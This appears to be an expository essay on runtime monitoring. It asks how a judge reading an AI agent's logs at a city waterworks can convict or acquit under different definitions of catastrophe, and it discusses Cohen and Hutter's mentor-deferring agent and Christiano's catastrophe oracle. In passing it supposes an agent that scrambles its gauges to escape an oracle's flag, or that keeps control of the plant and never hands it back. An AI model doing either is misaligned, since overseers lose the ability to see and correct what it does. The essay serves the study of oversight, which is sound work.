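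The remaining three combinations contain requirements of both kinds. For example, suppose the catastrophe is that the agent fails a self-test at step 1 and the supply later goes down for good. If the agent passes the test, the judge acquits after one line. If it fails, only the requirement that the supply always come back remains, and the judge will never reach a verdict. Bauer proves that every temporal-logic property that is not monitorable has some finite log after which the good and the catastrophic continuations are both dense, as they are for "Permanent outage" from the start.

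Bauer shows that when a council combines finitely many monitorable rules with "and", "or" and "not", the resulting rule is also monitorable. Such combinations do not always preserve liveness. They preserve monitorability because the boundary of the combined rule lies inside the union of the separate boundaries, and a finite union of closed sets with empty interior also has empty interior.

Deciding whether a formula is monitorable can take a lot of memory, and published results conflict on how much. Bauer gives a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic, as recognising safety is. The proof relies on an earlier claim that liveness can be recognised in polynomial memory. Peled and Havelund cite a later result that recognising liveness takes exponential memory in the worst case, and they derive the same for monitorability. If that result is right, Bauer's bound for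 formulas is wrong. The conflict does not extend to requirements given directly as Büchi automata, for which Bollig also reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### A monitorable definition with a silent judge

Suppose the council combines two of its definitions, so that a history is catastrophic if it contains "Poisoning" or "Permanent outage". The requirement is monitorable because any log can continue with a poisoned reading, and the judge would then convict.

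The judge never reaches a verdict on a history without poison. The judge cannot acquit, because poison may come later. Even if the supply fails on the second day and never returns, the judge cannot convict, because at any point the water may still come back. "Permanent outage" on its own fails the test for monitorability. Adding poison, an unrelated catastrophe, makes the definition pass, even though the judge is no better at detecting outages.

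Pnueli and Zaks require only that a verdict remain possible, and here the only event that could produce one is something everyone at the waterworks is trying to prevent. Under the requirement behind "Poisoning" alone, the judge also gives no verdict on any history without poison, but this is harmless because all those histories are in P.

An empty interior also doesn't make the boundary improbable. Suppose the chance of a poisoned reading is 1/4 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3 and so on, independently at each step. The probability that none ever appears is (3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × …, which equals 1/2. The judge would therefore have a 1/2 chance of waiting forever, even though the definition passes the test.

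Every obligation property, meaning a finite Boolean combination of safety and co-safety properties, is monitorable, but the same example shows that some monitorable requirements are not obligation properties. The council's combined requirement is monitorable, yet no obligation property can express that the supply keeps coming back for ever, even among histories without poison. Bauer reports that Yliès Falcone and colleagues at first took the monitorable requirements to be exactly the obligation properties and later corrected this.

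### Stricter and looser definitions

Aceto and colleagues observe that researchers have never agreed on one definition of monitorability. For example, the requirement that failure never occurs and success eventually does is monitorable for Pnueli and Zaks, because a failure can always still happen and would prove the requirement violated, but not under several other definitions, which admit only certain safety properties. They conclude that monitorability is a spectrum, with more requirements qualifying as one demands less of the monitor. On endless histories, each level of their hierarchy corresponds to a condition on the boundary.

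| What the judge has to manage | Condition on the boundary | A use for it |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on every history | It is empty | A contract that must end in a ruling |
| A conviction on every catastrophic history | It lies inside P | An alarm |
| An acquittal on every history in P | It lies inside C | A sign-off |
| A verdict still possible after every log | It has empty interior | Deciding whether to keep monitoring |
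| A verdict possible at the outset | It is not all of Ω | Deciding whether to start |

The top row depends on treating all histories as endless. Aceto and colleagues also allow runs that stop, which makes the empty log a complete run. A judge who has to settle every run must then rule on the empty log immediately. That ruling would bind the judge for every longer run, so only the two trivial requirements would meet the top row's condition. On endless histories, "Late handback" meets it too.

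The two bottom rows correspond to two readings of Pnueli and Zaks that Aceto and colleagues distinguish. The stronger reading requires that a verdict be reachable from every log, while the weaker requires this only from some log. Most researchers prefer the stronger reading, but Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, defend using the weaker one in practice. They add a fourth verdict, "give up", which the monitor returns as soon as it reads an ugly prefix.

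Ferrando and Cardoso's example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Its radiation readings may stay low until they become high or medium. If radiation becomes high, the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone. If it becomes medium, the rover must keep inspecting tanks forever. Under the stronger reading, this requirement is not monitorable, and an engineer would normally discard it. But the monitor can confirm the move to the decontamination zone, and it can report a violation if some other event comes before radiation has risen. It becomes useless only after a medium reading, and it then stops and releases its memory and computing time, which are scarce on a robot. Their tool finds the states where the monitor should stop by searching a finished monitor for inconclusive states from which no path leads to a verdict.

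For the waterworks, a verdict of "give up" would stop the council from paying for a monitor that can no longer find anything, but it wouldn't help the city if the catastrophe happened later. Anyone defining catastrophe has most reason to want the condition for an alarm, which is that the boundary lies inside P. This is the same as requiring P to be a safety property. Monitorability in the usual sense is too weak to guarantee an alarm. The condition for a verdict on every history is stronger than an alarm needs, though the council may want it for other reasons.

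### What a deadline buys

Since the judge can never convict under "No handback", the council may want to add a deadline. For a whole number N, let C_N be the set of histories in which the agent does not return control within the first N steps. "Late handback" is C_100. The judge can always either convict or acquit under C_N by step N.

C_N is a different catastrophe from "No handback". An agent that hands back control at step 101 meets the original requirement, but with N = 100 the judge has already convicted it, and nothing it does later can lift the conviction. A larger N spares more of the agents that hand back control late, but it also delays the other convictions. At one step a minute, N = 100 gives the agent an hour and forty minutes, while N = 10,080 lets an agent that has seized the plant run it for a week before the judge can convict. No choice of N makes the two catastrophes the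 same, because "No handback" is the intersection of all the sets C_N, and each of them contains some histories in which control does come back.

A deadline helps less with "Permanent outage". If the council decides that N consecutive steps without water are a catastrophe, the requirement becomes a safety property, and the judge can convict as soon as an outage reaches N steps. Acquittal remains impossible, since an outage of N steps can begin at any time. The verdict also depends on the choice of N. If the supply fails for eight hours every night, the judge would convict the agent on the first night with N = 480, but would never convict it for the nightly failures with N = 1,440, a full day. With either deadline, a year-long outage counts as a catastrophe, which it did not under the original definition. This is probably closer to what the council meant.

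The same change appears in the study of real-time systems. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, contrasts response, which requires that something good eventually happens, with bounded response, which requires that it happens within a certain time. Response is a standard liveness property, but bounded response has many characteristics of safety. Henzinger attributes this to the usually unstated assumption that time keeps advancing.

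The assumption matters when the deadline is 100 minutes instead of 100 steps and every line of the log carries an exact time. Suppose the entries come at minutes 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, with each step taking half the remaining time. The log has infinitely many lines, but all of them come before minute 100. If the agent never returns control in this history, it has missed the deadline, yet after every prefix it still has time to return control. The history is catastrophic but has no bad prefix, so the requirement is not a safety property.

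No real clock behaves like this, and excluding such histories repairs the classification. Henzinger excludes them by making both definitions depend on a background condition, such as time progressing. If the judge considers only histories in which the clock eventually passes every minute, every missed deadline shows up in a finite log. This assumption is unnecessary for deadlines in steps, because step 100 always comes after 99 others. With deadlines in minutes, there is also no fixed step by which every case is closed, since an agent might take any number of steps in 100 minutes.

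Bollig points out that a monitor that reacts only to new events cannot draw a conclusion from their absence. Suppose the water agent writes to its log only when it acts, and it stops writing at minute 60 without having returned control. A judge who waits for the next entry may still be waiting at minute 5,000, so the judge needs a clock and a timeout to convict on time.

### Thresholds on reward

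Researchers often train agents with a numerical reward at each step, and one could define catastrophe as a total reward that is too low. Whether a judge can apply such a definition depends on how the rewards are added up.

Let each reward r_t lie between 0 and 1. A discounted return gives later rewards less weight, by a factor γ for each step of delay. With a normalising factor that keeps the total between 0 and 1, it is

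G = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

Take γ = 0.9, and call a history catastrophic if G is below 0.5. Write S_n for the part of G that the first n rewards contribute. All later rewards together can add at most γⁿ, so after n steps the judge knows that

S_n ≤ G ≤ S_n + γⁿ.

The judge convicts once the upper limit is below 0.5 and acquits once the lower limit is at least 0.5. If the agent earns nothing, S_n stays at zero, and the upper limit is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 after six steps and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 after seven. The judge convicts at step 7 because no later reward can bring the agent's total up to 0.5. An agent that earns the full reward for seven steps has secured about 0.522, so the judge acquits it.

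If G differs from the threshold by more than 0.01, the judge reaches a verdict within 44 steps, because 0.9⁴⁴ is less than 0.01. Only an exact tie can keep the judge waiting forever. An agent that earns 0.5 at every step has a return of exactly 0.5, but at each step the limits on its return still lie on either side of 0.5. This history is not catastrophic, because its return is not below the threshold, yet the judge can never acquit it. The judge can therefore convict every catastrophic history but acquit only some of the others. If the council changed "below 0.5" to "at most 0.5", the same history would become a catastrophe that the judge never announces. The judge could then convict only some catastrophic histories but acquit all the others.

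The verdicts come quickly because discounting gives the distant future almost no weight. Under this definition, an agent that performs perfectly for seven minutes is acquitted even if it then leaves the city without water forever. A discount factor closer to 1 postpones this problem but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99, a run of zero rewards leads to a conviction at step 69 instead of step 7.

A threshold on the long-run average reward avoids this short-sightedness, but the judge can then never convict or acquit, as with "Permanent outage". Let the long-run average be the limit of (r₁ + … + r_n)/n as n grows, or the lower limit if the averages do not converge, and call a history catastrophic if its long-run average is below 0.5. No finite number of steps affects this limit, so every log is inconclusive. After a million steps with no reward, the agent could earn the full reward forever and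 bring the average up to 1, and after a million perfect steps, it could earn nothing more and bring the average down to 0.

Both thresholds turn a number into a yes-or-no requirement before the judge begins. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç) extends the two concepts to properties that assign a number to each endless history, and *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) develops that work further. After every step, a judge who reports numbers could publish the range of discounted returns still possible, from S_n to S_n + γⁿ, and anyone could apply their own threshold. For the long-run average, the range would be 0 to 1 at every step.

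## Judges that score finite histories

So far the council has written its definition first, and the judge has used it to determine what each log shows. Many models of catastrophe start from the judge instead. An engineer or a program reads finite logs and flags some of them, and the definition of catastrophe must be derived from those flags. A flag is weaker than a conviction, because the judge may flag a log at step 50 but not the longer log at step 51. The definition therefore needs a rule for turning flags on finite logs into a verdict on an infinite history.

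### Four ways to read the flags

Let F be the set of finite histories that the judge flags. An endless history has infinitely many prefixes, and it could count as catastrophic if F contains at least one of them, all of them, infinitely many, or all but finitely many. Suppose the judge flags a log whenever its latest reading shows the supply down. (We leave out the empty log, which has no readings.) The four rules then define four different catastrophes, in which the supply is down at least once, at every reading, infinitely often, or at every reading from some point on.

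| A history is catastrophic if the judge flags | With the outage flags, this means | Class of the requirement P |
|---|---|---|
| some prefix | the supply is down at least once | safety |
| every prefix | the supply never comes up at all | guarantee |
| infinitely many prefixes | the supply keeps failing, for ever | persistence |
| all but finitely many prefixes | the supply goes down for good ("Permanent outage") | recurrence |

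The class names come from Manna and Pnueli, who use the same four operations to build sets of endless sequences from sets of finite ones. In their scheme, "some prefix" gives a guarantee property, "every prefix" a safety property, "infinitely many" a recurrence property and "all but finitely many" a persistence property. The table swaps guarantee with safety and recurrence with persistence because the names describe P, while the flags build C. A history has no flagged prefix exactly when all its prefixes are unflagged, and it has only finitely many flagged prefixes exactly when all but finitely many are unflagged.

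The city's five definitions fit this scheme with suitable flags. "Poisoning" and "Late handback" use the "some prefix" reading, and the judge flags logs that show poison or that reach step 100 without a handback, respectively. "No handback" uses the "every prefix" reading, and the judge flags each log in which the agent has not yet returned control. "Audit" also uses "every prefix", and the judge flags a log unless the agent has passed an audit and spent every earlier step at the test site. The requirement for "Audit" is thus a guarantee property, although it is neither a safety nor a liveness property. Manna and Pnueli describe their classification as in some sense orthogonal to the one into safety and liveness. Their classification also separates "No handback" from "Permanent outage", although both requirements are liveness properties.

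The "some prefix" reading makes P a safety property whatever the judge flags, because the flagged logs are Gumm's set of disallowed finite histories, and each of them is a bad prefix. A council that wants an alarm can get one by choosing this reading, but the flags have to suit it. With the outage flags, one dry minute in twenty years counts as a catastrophe. The flags can also come later than necessary. If the judge flags a log one step after the first poisoned reading, the flag appears at step 51, though a sound judge could have flagged the log at step 50.

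The choice of reading matters much less if the judge never withdraws a flag. Once one prefix is flagged, every longer prefix is too, so "some", "infinitely many" and "all but finitely many" pick out the same histories. Manna and Pnueli use this to show that the recurrence and persistence classes each contain all the guarantee properties. Any judge can be made to keep its flags by also flagging every finite history that has a flagged prefix, and this does not change which endless histories have some flagged prefix. Removing the flag from every finite history that has an unflagged prefix similarly shows that both classes contain all the safety properties.

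Some definitions need more than one set of flags. Suppose a history is catastrophic if contamination alarms keep coming forever but, from some step on, nobody flushes the pipes again. The condition on alarms needs the "infinitely many" reading and the condition on flushing needs "all but finitely many", and no single set of flags gives this catastrophe under any of the four readings. To avoid the catastrophe, a history with infinitely many alarms must also have infinitely many flushes, a requirement that Manna and Pnueli call a reactivity property.

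### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) use the "some prefix" reading to prove that an idealised agent probably avoids a catastrophe that nobody has described to it. Their histories record an action, an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An event E is a set of pairs (h, a), where h is a finite history and a is the action that follows it. E happens at step t if the pair of the history before step t and the action aₜ is in E. E has happened by step t if it happened at step t or earlier, so once E has happened, it counts as having happened at every later step.

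The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. One of them, μ, is the true environment. Each model ν has a prior weight w(ν), and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by weight and keeps models from the top of the ranking until their weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected discounted reward under any of the kept models is highest. When β is closer to 1, the agent keeps more models and is more pessimistic.

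The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human, who then picks the action. It always defers if the worst case is zero under every policy. Otherwise it defers with a probability that depends on how much better the mentor might do. Cohen and Hutter prove that this probability goes to zero over time and that the agent's own policy comes to do at least as well as the mentor's. Their safety result, Theorem 11, is about the whole of the agent's life:

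Pr[ for every t, if E has not happened before step t, then E does not happen at step t unless the mentor chooses aₜ ] ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Here c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The theorem assumes that the set of world-models contains every model in some complexity class and that checking whether a pair belongs to E takes little enough computation for that class.

The proof uses a second world-model, μ_E, which makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. A program can compute μ_E by running μ and checking at each step whether the latest pair belongs to E, so μ_E is among the agent's models and has a positive prior weight. The constant c_E is w(μ_E)/w(μ). Because the two models' predictions are identical until E happens, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights at c_E until then.

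It remains to show that the agent keeps μ_E among its top models. The weight of the true model μ can fall by chance, but by a standard inequality for martingales (quantities whose expected next value equals their present value), the probability that it ever falls to w(μ)/c or below is at most 1/c. If we set c = c_E w(μ)/(1 − β), the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β as long as E has not happened, with at least the probability stated in the theorem. The models that the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β, so μ_E cannot be one of them. Any policy whose next action would make E happen then has a worst case of zero, because μ_E predicts only zeros from that step on. The agent prefers another policy if one has a positive worst case, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

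The bound depends on the extra model's prior weight, w(μ_E), which equals c_E w(μ). If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, then w(μ_E) is 0.001. With β = 0.9999, the agent respects the precedent with probability at least 0.9. With β = 0.99, the bound is −9, which guarantees nothing. The designers don't have to describe E, because the set includes a model for every sufficiently simple event from the start. But for a fixed β, the bound is informative only if w(μ_E) is greater than 1 − β. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than 1/(1 − β) models can meet this condition, or fewer than 10,000 when β is 0.9999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period in which the mentor takes every action would raise the weight of μ before the agent begins. This would not remove the factor c_E.

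The exception for the mentor covers even events that the agent makes much more likely, provided the mentor takes the final action. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, in a world where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Let E be the event that an observer, comparing a fair coin with one slightly biased towards heads, becomes 99% certain that the choices are not fair. A mentor acting alone would cause E with only some small probability. With the pessimistic agent in charge, E occurs with probability 1 for every β, because the agent learns to prefer heads. Theorem 11 implies that if β is close enough to 1, the agent itself probably doesn't take the action that completes E. The mentor therefore usually takes it, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to 99% certainty.

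The same thing can happen at the waterworks. Suppose the council defines E by the readings alone, as the set of pairs whose history contains a poisoned reading. The agent opens a tainted reservoir at step 10, and the poison shows up in the readings at step 50. The first pair in E is then the log up to step 50 together with any action at step 51. By that point every policy has a worst case of zero, so the agent defers, and whatever the mentor does completes the event. The theorem still holds, although the water is already poisoned. The model μ_E does give the agent some reason not to open the valve at step 10, since it predicts zero reward after the poisoning, but the bound doesn't cover that step. For the bound to cover it, the council would have to include the opening of the valve in E.

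"Permanent outage" causes a deeper problem, because μ_E has to cut the reward at an identifiable step. A world-model must produce each reward before it reads the next action, and when the supply goes down, nobody can tell from the log whether the outage is permanent. Knowing the true model μ isn't enough either, since the water's return may depend on what the agent does next. So no world-model can both agree with μ on every history without the catastrophe and predict zero reward from the moment a permanent outage begins.

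One could have the model predict zero reward forever after the first outage of any length, but that replaces the catastrophe with "the supply is down at least once". The model would also stop working after one short outage. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above zero, so as soon as the agent earns a reward after a five-minute outage, the model is refuted, its weight drops to zero, and it no longer deters the agent from a longer outage. A model that predicts zero reward only while the supply is down fails in the same way. A deadline, such as 1,440 steps without water, gives the event an identifiable step again, with the drawbacks that deadlines always have. The bound would then constrain whoever acts when the deadline expires, which may be long after the action that broke the pumps.

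### An oracle for episode transcripts

paulfchristiano (2019), in *Learning with catastrophes*, describes a judge who reads whole episodes. The username belongs to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who first published the essay in 2016. In his model, an agent goes through a sequence of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions and a reward. During training, an oracle can look at any transcript and mark it as catastrophic. The oracle might be a quality-assurance analyst, or, for an agent whose harmful actions look harmless to a human, a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

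Christiano proposes that the oracle mark a transcript only if it meets two conditions:

- the agent made a catastrophically bad decision;
- the agent's observations are plausible, so that one has a right to expect the agent to handle them.

The second condition, plausibility, is needed because the oracle also judges transcripts that no real episode has produced. In the simplest training method, the learner runs in every possible environment, and each catastrophic transcript goes into its training data with a reward of −1. This works in principle but requires an exponential search, so Christiano suggests replacing the search with an adversary that plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Without the plausibility condition, the adversary could succeed by using absurd observations that the agent will never encounter.

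After training, a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. Christiano therefore uses the "some prefix" reading across episodes, with one episode as a step, and the requirement is a safety property. Within an episode, however, a flag can disappear as the transcript gets longer. Suppose the log contains a warning that the north reservoir is contaminated, and the agent opens the reservoir's valve at step 7. The oracle flags the transcript up to step 10. From step 11 on, every gauge in the city shows negative pressure and water at 400 degrees. Nobody could expect an agent to handle such observations, so the longer transcript fails the plausibility condition and the oracle no longer flags it, even though it still includes the decision at step 7.

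If the oracle evaluates only finished episodes, it never withdraws a flag, but its verdict depends on whether the episode ended at step 10 or step 11. An agent trained to avoid flags might learn to scramble the gauges after a bad decision, unless the oracle treats the scrambling as a bad decision too. The simplest fix is to test the plausibility of only the observations from before the bad decision. Later steps could then change neither condition, so flags would be permanent. Christiano's wording doesn't settle whether to limit the test this way, because it refers to the agent's observations in general.

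Christiano also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that this assumption is strong. Suppose the oracle judges only observations and the environment can do anything computable. For any observation that the oracle would mark as catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does, so no policy is safe. Either the environment has to be limited, or the oracle has to take the agent's actions into account.

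Another commenter, rmoehn, replies that Christiano's oracle does see actions and that the two conditions already deal with the problem. Shah answers that he wants to know what the oracle would have to be like in practice. If it marks only decisions that the agent could have known to be bad, training prevents only foreseeable catastrophes. The two eventually agree that the essay should have listed this as a property the oracle needs.

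Shah's objection holds for "Poisoning" as the city defined it. In some endless histories, the agent only ever waits and a poisoned reading still occurs. A judge can convict on every such history, but no policy can guarantee that none of them occurs. A plausibility condition alone wouldn't help, since an earthquake could plausibly crack a sewer next to a water main. The condition about bad decisions does help, but it excludes poisonings that an earthquake causes without any mistake by the agent. The council probably meant to include these, since they harm citizens just as much.

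### Judges who may change their minds

A sound judge has to be certain before announcing anything. A weaker requirement lets the judge guess "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe" after every step and change its guess at any time. The judge converges to the truth on a history if, from some step on, every guess is right.

This standard has a history in logic. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what becomes decidable if a decision procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, credit the idea to Putnam and to a 1965 paper by E. M. Gold, and apply it to scientific hypotheses tested against an endless stream of data. Their definitions carry over to a catastrophe set C as follows.

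- A judge **verifies C in the limit** if the guesses settle on "catastrophe" for every history in C and for no other history.
- A judge **refutes C in the limit** if the guesses settle on "no catastrophe" for every history in P and for no other history.
- A judge **decides C in the limit** by doing both, which means converging to the truth on every history.

Suppose a judge flags a finite history whenever it guesses "catastrophe". The judge verifies C in the limit exactly when C is the set of infinite histories for which it flags all but finitely many prefixes. It refutes C in the limit exactly when C is the set of infinite histories for which it flags infinitely many prefixes.

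Even if the council knows that its judge will eventually converge on the right answer, it may never know whether the current guess is final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* makes this point with William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. But such a judge can converge on histories where a sound judge would wait forever.

| Definition | A rule that converges on every history | Most changes of mind |
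|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Guess "no catastrophe" until a reading shows poison | 1 |
| No handback | Guess "catastrophe" until the agent returns control | 1 |
| Late handback | Guess "no catastrophe" unless step 100 passes without a handback | 1 |
| Audit | Guess "catastrophe" until the agent passes an audit without having left early | 1 |
| Poisoning or No handback | Guess "catastrophe" unless the agent has returned control and the water has never been poisoned | 2 |

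A sound judge can't identify an agent that keeps control forever, but the rule for "No handback" classifies it correctly from the first step. However, at step 1 the rule also outputs "catastrophe" for an agent that will return control at step 2, so the council can't act on this guess as it would on a proven catastrophe.

A long-standing criticism of convergence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Wesley Salmon, is that it permits any behaviour in the short run. A judge could guess at random for a million steps and still converge. Formal learning theorists have responded by also requiring as few changes of mind as possible, which restricts the early guesses considerably. A judge of "No handback" who starts with "no catastrophe" must eventually switch to "catastrophe" if control stays away, and must switch back if control later returns. So a judge who wants at most one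 change can start with "catastrophe" or offer no opinion, but can't say "no catastrophe" before control has come back. This requirement is a bad one for an alarm, because it allows the judge to call every new agent a catastrophe but not to call any of them harmless.

"Permanent outage" is missing from the table because no rule converges on every history.

**Theorem 4.** For "Permanent outage", no judge converges to the truth on every history, but there is a judge that converges to "catastrophe" on exactly the catastrophic histories.

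To prove the negative part, suppose a judge converges to the truth on every history. An adversary who controls the water supply can build a history on which the judge fails. The adversary turns the water off until the judge guesses "catastrophe". The judge must eventually guess this, because if the water stayed off for ever, the history would be catastrophic and the judge would have to settle on that guess. The adversary then turns the water on for one step, turns it off again, and waits for the next guess of "catastrophe", which must come for the same reason. Repeating this cycle for ever produces a history in which the supply comes back infinitely often, so there is no permanent outage and the history lies in P. But the judge guesses "catastrophe" infinitely often, so it never converges to the truth.

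The adversary needs to see the judge's guesses, but it doesn't need randomness or computing power, and the argument holds however much computing power the judge has. The proof assumes only that the judge settles on "no catastrophe" for exactly the histories in P, so it also shows that no judge refutes "Permanent outage" in the limit. Gold used an adversary in a related problem, where a learner sees the strings of an unknown language one at a time and has to settle on the right language. As *Language Generation in the Limit* recounts, he proved that no learner can do this in general, even for families as simple as the regular languages, which finite automata can recognise.

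For the positive part, suppose the judge guesses "catastrophe" whenever the latest reading shows the supply down, and "no catastrophe" otherwise. If the supply goes down for good at step 900, every guess from then on is "catastrophe". If there is no permanent outage, the supply is up at infinitely many steps, and the judge guesses "no catastrophe" at each of them. The condition has to require these infinitely many "no catastrophe" guesses, because a judge that guessed "catastrophe" at every step of every history would also settle on the right answer for every catastrophic history.

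This judge also settles on the right answer if the supply fails a few times and then stays up. Its guesses alternate forever only in histories such as the one where the supply fails every night and returns every morning. The council would then get an alarm every night and a retraction every morning, and it could not tell from any single alarm whether the water was coming back.

A theorem reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the two sides differ. A method can reliably find the right answer among competing hypotheses if and only if each hypothesis can be written as a countable list of claims joined by "or", each of which the evidence would eventually refute if it were false. "Permanent outage" can be written this way, because it means that the supply is down from step 1 on, or from step 2 on, and so on. One working tap at a late enough step would refute any one of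 these claims. The opposite hypothesis, that the supply keeps coming back forever, can't be written this way, so no method can reliably decide between the two.

The theorem also depends on what the judge may assume. The encyclopedia gives the example of an ornithologist choosing between two hypotheses: all ravens are black with finitely many exceptions, or all are white with finitely many exceptions. No finite sample can refute either one, because any birds of the other colour could be exceptions. It would therefore be a mistake to keep a hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it. But if one of the two hypotheses is known to be true, the ornithologist can switch whenever more than 70% of the ravens seen so far have the other colour. This rule eventually settles on the true hypothesis because there are only finitely many exceptions.

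If the council knew that the supply would eventually stay up or stay down for good, the judge who goes by the latest reading would converge on every remaining history. The adversary in the proof must be able to turn the water on and off forever, which a real waterworks may not allow.

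## Irreversibility and probability: how knowledge of the world changes the verdict

Suppose the city draws all its water from a single aquifer, a layer of rock that holds groundwater, and the log records that at step 300 the agent pumps so hard that seawater gets in and ruins it. Under "Permanent outage", a judge who knows only the log has to wait, because in some continuations clean water returns at step 301. A geologist who knows that the city has no other source and that this aquifer will never recover from the salt can convict at step 300. Both apply the same definition to the same log, but the geologist can rule out the continuations in which clean water returns.

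### Feasible histories

Let K be the set of endless histories that the judge's knowledge leaves possible. These are the feasible histories. So far K has been all of Ω. A finite history h is a **relative bad prefix** if at least one feasible history begins with h and every feasible history that does so lies in C:

∅ ≠ [h] ∩ K ⊆ C.

A relative good prefix is defined the same way, with P in place of C. The intersection must be nonempty, because otherwise a log that contradicts the judge's knowledge would justify both a conviction and an acquittal.

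Kupferman and Vardi (2015), in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, define relative bad prefixes for finite-state systems. Their example is a system that should eventually respond to every request, which is a liveness property. Some input may drive this system into an error state in which it stops responding. If a run reaches that state with a request outstanding, every continuation the system can produce violates the requirement, so the run up to that point is a relative bad prefix. They argue that, for this reason, a programmer learns more from the prefix than from a single endless run that goes wrong.

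*Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) lets K be any set of histories and calls it an assumption. The assumption may come from knowledge of the system or its environment, or from another monitor. The paper's main example, adapted to the waterworks, is the requirement that every alarm is eventually followed by a repair. A judge with no further knowledge can never reach a verdict on this requirement. Suppose the judge knows that the repair crew will resign for good if a second alarm comes before it has dealt with the first. The judge can then convict after two alarms in a row.

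Knowledge can also make acquittals possible. In an example from Bollig, a system runs normally until either an error or a certain harmless event occurs, and then runs normally forever. The requirement is that no error ever occurs. A judge who knows the system behaves this way can acquit as soon as the harmless event appears, whereas no finite log could justify an acquittal without that knowledge.

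The geologist can tell that an outage is permanent when the agent ruins the aquifer, but not when a pump breaks and nobody ever mends it, because a repair always remains possible. If the geologist also knew that the operators eventually mend every broken pump, the geologist would know that only a ruined aquifer can keep the supply down permanently. Every feasible catastrophe would then have a relative bad prefix, and the requirement would be a safety property relative to K. Henzinger and Saraç's definition allows this assumption, but Kupferman and Vardi's graphs do not, because every infinite path through the graph counts as possible, including one on which the pump stays broken.

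Learning more about which histories are feasible never makes the judge miss or delay an alarm on a history that remains feasible. If every catastrophic history in K has a relative bad prefix, the same is true for every subset of K, a result that Henzinger and Saraç take from Henzinger's earlier work.

Learning more about the world can make a requirement unmonitorable. The requirement for the definition that combines "Poisoning" with "Permanent outage" is monitorable only because a poisoned reading could always come next. If the city seals its reservoirs so well that the judge knows poisoning is impossible, only the outage part remains, and no log will ever justify a verdict. Henzinger and Saraç give an example of this form. The judge is no worse off on any history that can still happen, because the seal has only removed the histories on which a verdict would have come. This is another reason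 not to treat monitorability as a measure of how well a judge can detect catastrophes.

### "Will never recover" and "can never recover"

People often describe an irreversible catastrophe in one of two ways, and the difference matters a great deal to a judge. "The supply will never recover" means the same as "Permanent outage". "The supply can never recover" means that at some step no feasible continuation brings the water back.

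Suppose the main pump breaks at step 400. A spare pump sits in a warehouse, and the operators could fit it within a day. If they never do, the city stays dry forever, even though recovery was possible at every step. A judge of "will never recover" has to keep waiting, however long the log grows. Now suppose the warehouse burns down at step 900, and the judge knows that nobody can repair or replace either pump. Recovery becomes impossible at that step, so the judge can declare a catastrophe under both definitions.

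On feasible histories, "can never" implies "will never", but not the other way round. "Can never recover" also fits the "some prefix" reading if we flag each log after which no feasible continuation brings the water back. The requirement is therefore a safety property once K is fixed. A council that wants an alarm can get one by writing "can" instead of "will". Like adding a deadline, this changes the definition of the catastrophe, which now excludes a city that stays dry forever with a working pump in its warehouse. The council would have to decide whether to count that case as a catastrophe, as the city's residents probably would.

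The word "can" also leaves open whose actions count. If only the agent's actions count, an agent that has lost its connection to the pumps can never restore the supply, even if an operator could do it by hand in an hour. If everyone's actions count, including those of engineers not yet born, very few outages are irreversible. A definition also has to say whether recovery must be certain or only possible. For example, recovery is possible but not certain if every plan the operators have depends on the mountain road staying open this winter.

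Here, "can" covers anything the agent, the operators and outside helpers might do, and any chance event that the judge's knowledge allows. Recovery is possible if at least one feasible continuation contains it. A **trap** is a feasible finite history with no feasible continuation in which the supply is ever up again.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually use "trap" more narrowly, for a situation that the agent cannot escape by its own actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments. A regret bound limits how much less reward an agent gets while learning than the best policy would get. An agent that doesn't yet know which valve floods the aquifer may open that valve, and nothing it learns afterwards will make up the loss. Such a trap need not be one in the council's sense, because the operators may be able to escape a situation that the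 agent cannot.

### The act, the point of no return and the death

In a slower catastrophe, the agent releases a poison into the water mains at step 10. An antidote saves everyone if the operators hand it out by step 60. Otherwise, the first resident dies at step 100. The council defines the catastrophe as a death from the water, and the log records the release, any use of the antidote and every death.

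In this history, the act occurs at step 10, the point of no return at step 60 and the death at step 100. The definition refers only to the death, but how early the judge can convict depends on what the judge knows.

| What the judge knows | Earliest sound conviction |
|---|---|
| Only the log | Step 100, when the resident dies |
| How the poison and the antidote work | Step 60, if nobody has handed out the antidote |
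| Also that the operators will not hand it out | Step 10, when the agent releases the poison |
| Also that the agent's program releases the poison at step 10 | Before the first step |

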